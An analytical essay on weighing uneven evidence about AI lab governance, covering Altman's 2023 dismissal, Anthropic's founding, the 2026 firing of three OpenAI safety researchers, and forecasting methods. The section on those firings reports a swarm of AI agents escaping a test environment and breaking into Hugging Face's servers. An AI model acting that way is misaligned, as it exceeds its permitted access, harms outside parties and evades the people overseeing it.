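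The best evidence for the directors' account concerns matters they could check themselves, such as the GPT-4 approvals, the remark Altman attributed to McCauley and Altman's ownership of the startup fund. If these complaints are accurate, the board had good reason to think Altman misinformed it on matters within its responsibility, even without Murati's material. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reports that a former director who voted to remove him repeated the broader charge under oath.

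Some of the other complaints are weaker than they look when listed. One section of the memo concerned Dario Amodei's wish, years earlier, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, but he testified that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This complaint is about indecision, so it adds to the list without strengthening the case that Altman was dishonest.

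The directors' procedure is easier to criticise. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His criticism is more credible than most criticism of the old board because it also applies to him, though when he testified he still held a large stake in OpenAI, which the firing had endangered. Even if the directors were certain of the facts, they might have learned how the staff were likely to react by talking to the people named in the memo.

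Knowing how the episode ended makes the decision look worse than it may have been. It is fair to criticize the directors for not foreseeing the revolt only if they had reason to expect it. They could see that employees owned shares and that a share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion was coming. But they had appointed as interim chief executive someone who had complained about Altman, and they had reason to count on her support.

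### Why the directors gave way

The directors gave way after the staff letter of Monday 20 November, which Murati and Sutskever both signed. Most accounts give a final count of 747 signatures, but Gizmodo gives 738, probably because people were still signing during the day. In the letter, staff complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations. The directors had such evidence in Sutskever's memo but kept it to themselves, partly to protect Murati.

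No contemporaneous record suggests that the directors learned that weekend that Altman had been candid. Such a discovery would have given them a good reason to reverse themselves and made his return evidence in his favour. In a post that Monday, Sutskever expressed regret for his part in the board's actions but did not withdraw any allegation. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he testified in 2026 that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also said in his deposition that he was not worried about losing his own shares, but an interested witness would say that whether or not it was true.

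Murati has given a similar reason. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, and that she had always been clear about what she needed to do. But Toner testified that Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of Murati's appearance, includes both remarks. Murati's fear for the company is credible, since she told Altman during those days that things were "very bad". Her claim to have been clear throughout is the sort that people make once a crisis has ended well, and the directors who had appointed her on Friday evidently didn't know which side she was on.

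The directors also disagreed about how much the company's survival mattered. At a meeting that weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent. The staff letter quoted a remark to that effect on the Monday, Toner defended the view in an interview in December, and Sutskever described the exchange two years later, adding that she had put it "even more directly". Her remark is among the best-attested statements of the episode because it was recorded at the time and she later confirmed it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at that point was "definitely" no.

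Toner was also under pressure. She told the Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the company might collapse and that she would be breaching her duties if she did not resign immediately. Robison reports that Toner called this an intimidation tactic. The lawyer might have called it legal advice, and both descriptions could be accurate. Either way, the warning was about what would happen to OpenAI, not whether Altman had told the truth.

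The terms of the settlement also suggest that the directors had not concluded that their accusations were false. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. The directors would otherwise have had little reason to insist on these terms or on an investigation. The new board hired its lawyers seventeen days after the agreement that brought Altman back, so the agreement can't have depended on what the lawyers found.

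## Comparing labs and making forecasts from uneven records

OpenAI's dismissal of Altman has been examined more closely than any other AI company's boardroom decision, largely because Musk's lawsuit made so many of OpenAI's internal documents public. Researchers have few such documents from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a lab that nobody has sued can look better governed simply because outsiders know less about it.

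### What a clean record is worth

Suppose two labs have each had ten serious failures of oversight, such as an executive misinforming the board about a safety test. At the first lab, lawsuits and leaks give each failure a 0.6 chance of becoming public. At the second, the chance is 0.1. The public would hear of about six failures at the first lab and one at the second, and the second would look much better run to most people. Dividing the number of known failures by the chance of exposure would correct the mistake, but nobody knows that chance for a real lab. When the chance is small, the estimate is also very unstable. One more known failure at the second lab would double its estimate from ten to twenty.

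A clean record would be much stronger evidence of few failures at the first lab than at the second. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a lab has had three failures or ten, and finds none. At the first lab, this favours three over ten by a factor of about 610, because ten failures would almost never all stay hidden there. At the second, the factor is only about 2. These figures assume that failures come to light independently, but one lawsuit usually exposes many at once. So the first thing to find out about a lab with a clean record is whether anyone has ever forced it to disclose its internal records.

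A lack of public evidence about a lab's board can even be a bad sign. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's directors exists because they challenged Altman. If a board approves whatever its chief executive proposes, there are no disputes to leak.

Regulators have also made OpenAI easier to study. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over the company's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed the restructuring. The one it considers most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding about safety and security. A lab that never needed a regulator's consent may have had no reason to write down such a promise, so the number of written promises partly reflects who had leverage over a lab.

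Even at OpenAI the record is much better for some years than for others. Outsiders can now read what Brockman wrote to himself in 2017. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked the company for that summer's logs of several security incidents involving its models. According to Representative Casar's office (2026), OpenAI replied without releasing them.

The fairest comparison between two labs uses only the kinds of records that both have, such as safety reports, charters, voting rights and public statements about departures. Court exhibits remain useful for understanding OpenAI, but they should not count against it in the comparison. A comparison limited in this way will usually support a modest claim about formal rules.

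The shared records may contain little about why an executive left. In January 2026 Murati announced that her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, had "parted ways" with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. An hour later OpenAI announced that it had hired him. Drew, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the two companies gave different accounts, and that Murati had told staff the company fired Zoph for unethical conduct. Murati was the main source of the case against Altman, but here she was the chief executive explaining a departure, so her account needs the same testing as Altman's.

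### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they announced Anthropic the following year. Forecasters care why they left, because founders who quit over safety seem more likely to sacrifice revenue for it.

When OpenAI announced the departure on 29 December 2020, it thanked Amodei, credited him with sharing its goal of responsible AI, and reported that the leavers had said their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. The remark about products is more useful than the conventional thanks, because OpenAI published it before anyone knew what Anthropic would become, and the leavers could have contradicted it. However, it covers only their plans and doesn't describe their grievances.

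Amodei gave a fuller explanation four years later, in November 2024, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling products. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision with people he trusted than to argue with somebody else's. This may not be a statement against interest, even though he was rejecting a flattering story about walking away from big business, because Anthropic had by then taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google and that story would have made him look inconsistent.

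Hao's *Empire of AI*, as summarised by 中国企业家杂志, gives much more detail. Amodei wanted OpenAI to build the strongest models first and use its lead to study their risks before releasing them. He proposed using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him. He also moved computing power away from a project on the video game Dota 2, which annoyed Brockman, who had worked hard on it. Amodei's team set up private channels and documents that even other executives could not open.

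In 2020 the team argued with Murati's product group about how soon customers should be able to use GPT-3. OpenAI opened access in June, and in September Microsoft announced an exclusive licence. Hao reports that Microsoft also got access to the model's weights. Amodei and several others then went separately to the board with their doubts about Altman. They felt he was settling important matters before they had discussed them properly.

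Hao's reporting partly supports Amodei's denial. One member of his team told her that OpenAI obviously had to raise money and do commercial work, but worried that the company was trading something it did not yet fully understand. The denial should not be taken to mean that Microsoft was irrelevant, though, because the people who thought Altman had understated Microsoft's access also feared that OpenAI could not stop Microsoft from using an unsafe model.

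Amodei's talk of competing visions also leaves out a struggle over who would run the company. Sutskever testified that Amodei had earlier wanted to lead all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Hao adds that timing was a motive, because Anthropic's founders expected training costs to keep rising and thought the chance to start an independent company would not last.

Safety and control are hard to separate here, because people who think their company is being careless will want the power to stop it. It would help to know whether Amodei would have stayed if OpenAI had met his conditions. If so, he left because he lacked control, though he may have wanted control for safety reasons.

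Anthropic's founders very probably left OpenAI after a long dispute about how quickly to release models, what Microsoft should get and who should decide. The evidence doesn't support the simpler claims that they left purely over safety or that they lost a power struggle and called it safety. Both companies, now in what Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) calls a bitter battle, have far more at stake in the story than they did then, so anything the participants wrote in 2020 or early 2021 deserves extra weight. The most useful documents would be the complaints to the directors, the statement Amodei read to staff when he resigned, and whatever the founders showed their first investors.

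Hao also describes two rumours that affected OpenAI's releases. In 2020 its safety team saw less reason to delay GPT-3 after hearing that Google was about to release a similar model. In the autumn of 2022 its managers rushed out ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic might soon release a chatbot. Google's model did not appear at the time, and Anthropic, on Hao's account, had no plans to release anything soon. Even if the rumours were wrong, they could still explain OpenAI's decisions. Anthropic's founders say that OpenAI started the race by releasing ChatGPT, but OpenAI's managers apparently thought they were responding to Anthropic.

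### The three safety researchers dismissed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni worked on the investigation from OpenAI's side. Around the end of September OpenAI fired them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

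OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for a breach of trust. It first accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as insisting that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

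Like the old board's 2023 charge against Altman, this statement included no example. Each shows what OpenAI was prepared to defend, but not whether the charge was fair or was the real reason.

Balesni says they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and maintain that they acted within the norms of the time. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

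The two sides' accounts overlap more than their statements suggest. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them, so he did share some material, and the dispute is about whether any of it was still sensitive and who had approved sharing it. Korbak's phrase "the way I communicated" could refer to his frankness with METR or to his use of an unapproved channel. Retaliation doesn't readily explain why OpenAI also fired Wang, whose case has no obvious link to a safety complaint. OpenAI's stated reason doesn't explain why two of the three people it fired had worked on an investigation that embarrassed the company.

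OpenAI had a motive to resent outside scrutiny that summer. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in September that the company may have limited the independent audit. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 29 October letter in which 20 House Democrats asked Altman about the firings. They wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI had left this out of an earlier reply to Congress. The motive makes retaliation more plausible, but many companies with such a motive don't retaliate.

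OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another group involved in the audit. The lawmakers repeated this claim, which appears to come from the Wall Street Journal, so their letter is not a second source for it. The setting itself is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since many careful people use it, and Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email. But if the report is right, some of the best evidence of what the three shared no longer exists. These other records would help:

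| Record | What would support OpenAI's reason | What would support the researchers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on sharing information, with their dates | A written rule already banned what they did | The rule was vague, or newer than the conduct |
| Investigation file | A specific breach prompted it | Their safety work or METR's findings prompted it |
| Notes of the dismissal meetings | Managers named particular breaches | Managers objected to contact with outside safety groups in general |
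| METR's copies of its exchanges with Korbak | He sent material that OpenAI had not cleared | He sent only what OpenAI had agreed to share |
| Balesni's messages to his managers and directors | Nobody approved what he shared | They knew about it and approved |
| Wang's IT requests and the email access log | She never asked to lose access, or read many messages | She asked before the incident and opened one message by accident |
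| Treatment of other staff who broke the same rules | OpenAI dismissed them too | OpenAI warned them or did nothing |

Evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff would help most, because a company can use a genuine breach as a pretext for dismissal. If an engineer who chatted with a supplier over disappearing messages kept his job, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely. The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, but a fair comparison also needs people who broke the same rules without raising concerns.

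The researchers also mention a rumour that somebody shared a board-level memo, and write that OpenAI never raised it with them. The investigation file could settle this too. If it shows that the memo was a reason for firing them, the explanations they received were incomplete.

For now, a researcher can't say which reason was the main one, because each side would have made nearly the same general statement whether or not it was right. Smaller claims are easier to believe, such as Wang's statement that she told the executive within minutes that she had opened the sensitive email, because the executive could contradict her.

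### Forecasting when the explanation is uncertain

Forecasters who use OpenAI's history to predict what other labs will do often choose the likeliest explanation and reason as if it were certain. It is better to make a forecast under each explanation and average them, giving each one a weight equal to its probability. Suppose the question is whether another leading lab's board will overrule its chief executive on a safety matter in the next five years. The calculation is

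chance of overruling = sum, over the explanations, of (chance that the explanation is right × chance of overruling if it is right)

If safety was the main reason for Altman's dismissal, a board has already overruled its chief executive on safety once, and a forecaster might put the chance of another case at 0.30. If the directors acted mainly because of distrust or faction, there is no such precedent, and the chance might be 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, as are the two researchers' weights:

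| Main reason for the 2023 dismissal | Chance of overruling if this is right | First researcher's weight | Second researcher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Faction | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Forecast | | 7.5 percent | 20 percent |

The first researcher's forecast is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent. If this researcher had assumed that trust was the reason, the forecast would have been too low, at 5 percent. The second researcher's forecast would have been too high, at 30 percent instead of 20.

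The forecast is 0.05 plus a quarter of the probability assigned to safety, because trust and faction lead to the same conditional chance. Whether distrust or faction drove the directors therefore doesn't affect the forecast. The nine pieces of evidence weighed earlier gave safety a probability of 0.03, which produces a forecast of about 6 percent. Leaving out both the executives' accounts and Murati's evidence raised that probability to 0.34, which produces a forecast of about 13.5 percent. On these numbers, the forecast can more than double depending on whose accounts a researcher trusts.

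Finding the directors' private messages might settle the question. The first researcher should expect a 90 percent chance that the forecast will move to 5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it will move to 30 percent, which averages 7.5 percent. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise the forecast on average should raise it now.

The conditional probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation because they rest on one case at a company with an unusual board. Another lab's founders may control the votes, or its directors may lack the information to disagree with the chief executive. If the chance of overruling were 0.10 under the safety explanation, the two researchers' forecasts would be 5.5 and 8 percent, and their disagreement about 2023 would make little difference to the forecasts. It is worth trying several values before spending weeks on the history.

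Records of the outcome are uneven too, because a board may overrule a chief executive without outsiders finding out. If each case has a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the first researcher should put the probability of a public case at only 1.5 percent. Five years without a public case would lower the probability that a board had overruled its chief executive from 7.5 percent to about 6.1 percent. A forecasting question should therefore specify whether it is about the event or a public report of it.

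### Interviewing executives

Researchers who can question executives directly may be able to fill some of these gaps. Jeffrey Berry, a political scientist who interviewed Washington lobbyists, warned in *Validity and Reliability Issues in Elite Interviewing* (2002) that interviewees have no duty to be objective or even truthful. They agree to talk because they want to get something across. He suggested, among other things, asking them to criticise their own case. A researcher could ask an OpenAI manager what Korbak would say about the rules on METR, and ask Korbak which of his messages would look worst to a manager.

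Oisín Tansey argued in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007) that researchers reconstructing a decision should start by interviewing people known to have been involved and ask them who else was. He argued against choosing interviewees at random, because a random sample could miss the few people who made the decision. Asking for referrals can limit a researcher to one faction, since people tend to recommend colleagues who agree with them. It helps to start with people from opposing sides and to ask each of them to name someone who would tell the story differently.

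Interviewers should ask about events before motives. An executive who first explains that a delay was about safety is likely to fit their account of the meetings and dates to that explanation. It is better to start with when the launch date moved, who was in the room, what information they had and what happened the next morning, and only then ask what they were worried about. An awkward answer about the sequence of events is also more useful if the interviewee hasn't yet committed to a reason.

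Researchers should ask for documents before and during the interview. A calendar or an old email may correct a date or help the executive remember more. An executive who refuses to share a document may still say whether it exists, who wrote it and who has a copy, so the researcher knows where to look next.

After the interview, each claim needs its own entry recording who made it, whether they took part, heard about it or read about it, and what could check it. This is how the grading might look for the founders' departure:

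| Claim, from Hao's account | How an informant could know | What to ask for | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei read a prepared statement to staff on a video call | Everyone on the call heard it | The statement or a recording | Very probable |
| Several people complained to the board about Altman | They, or the directors, took part | Emails to directors from autumn 2020 | Probable |
| A rumour about Google changed the safety team's mind on GPT-3 | By taking part, or by guessing at colleagues' reasons | Chat messages from spring 2020 | Possible |
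| The founders feared that it would soon cost too much to start a lab | Only the founders knew this directly | Their notes or first investor presentation | Possible |

All four claims come from the same book, and a single grade for Hao, or for any executive she interviewed, would hide the differences between the claims. Grading each claim separately also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the chat messages turned up and nobody in them mentioned Google, a researcher would lower the third claim's grade and leave the first claim's unchanged.

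Excluding executives' accounts would still leave researchers relying on people with a stake in the events. Some researchers favor exclusion because executives are skilled at presenting themselves and have plenty of other chances to be heard. But excluding OpenAI's explanation of the 2026 dismissals would leave the explanation given by three people who had just lost their jobs. Leaving out Altman's version of the 2020 split while keeping Amodei's would mean choosing one chief executive over his competitor. Leaving out both would still not remove their influence, because many of the unnamed insiders in later reporting worked for one of them.

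The worry about executives does apply to access, because a researcher who hopes for another interview next year has a reason to go easy on the person who grants it. One protection is to send every side the same specific questions and publish them along with any refusals. OpenAI has alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, so the obvious request is for one example, with its date and the rule it broke.
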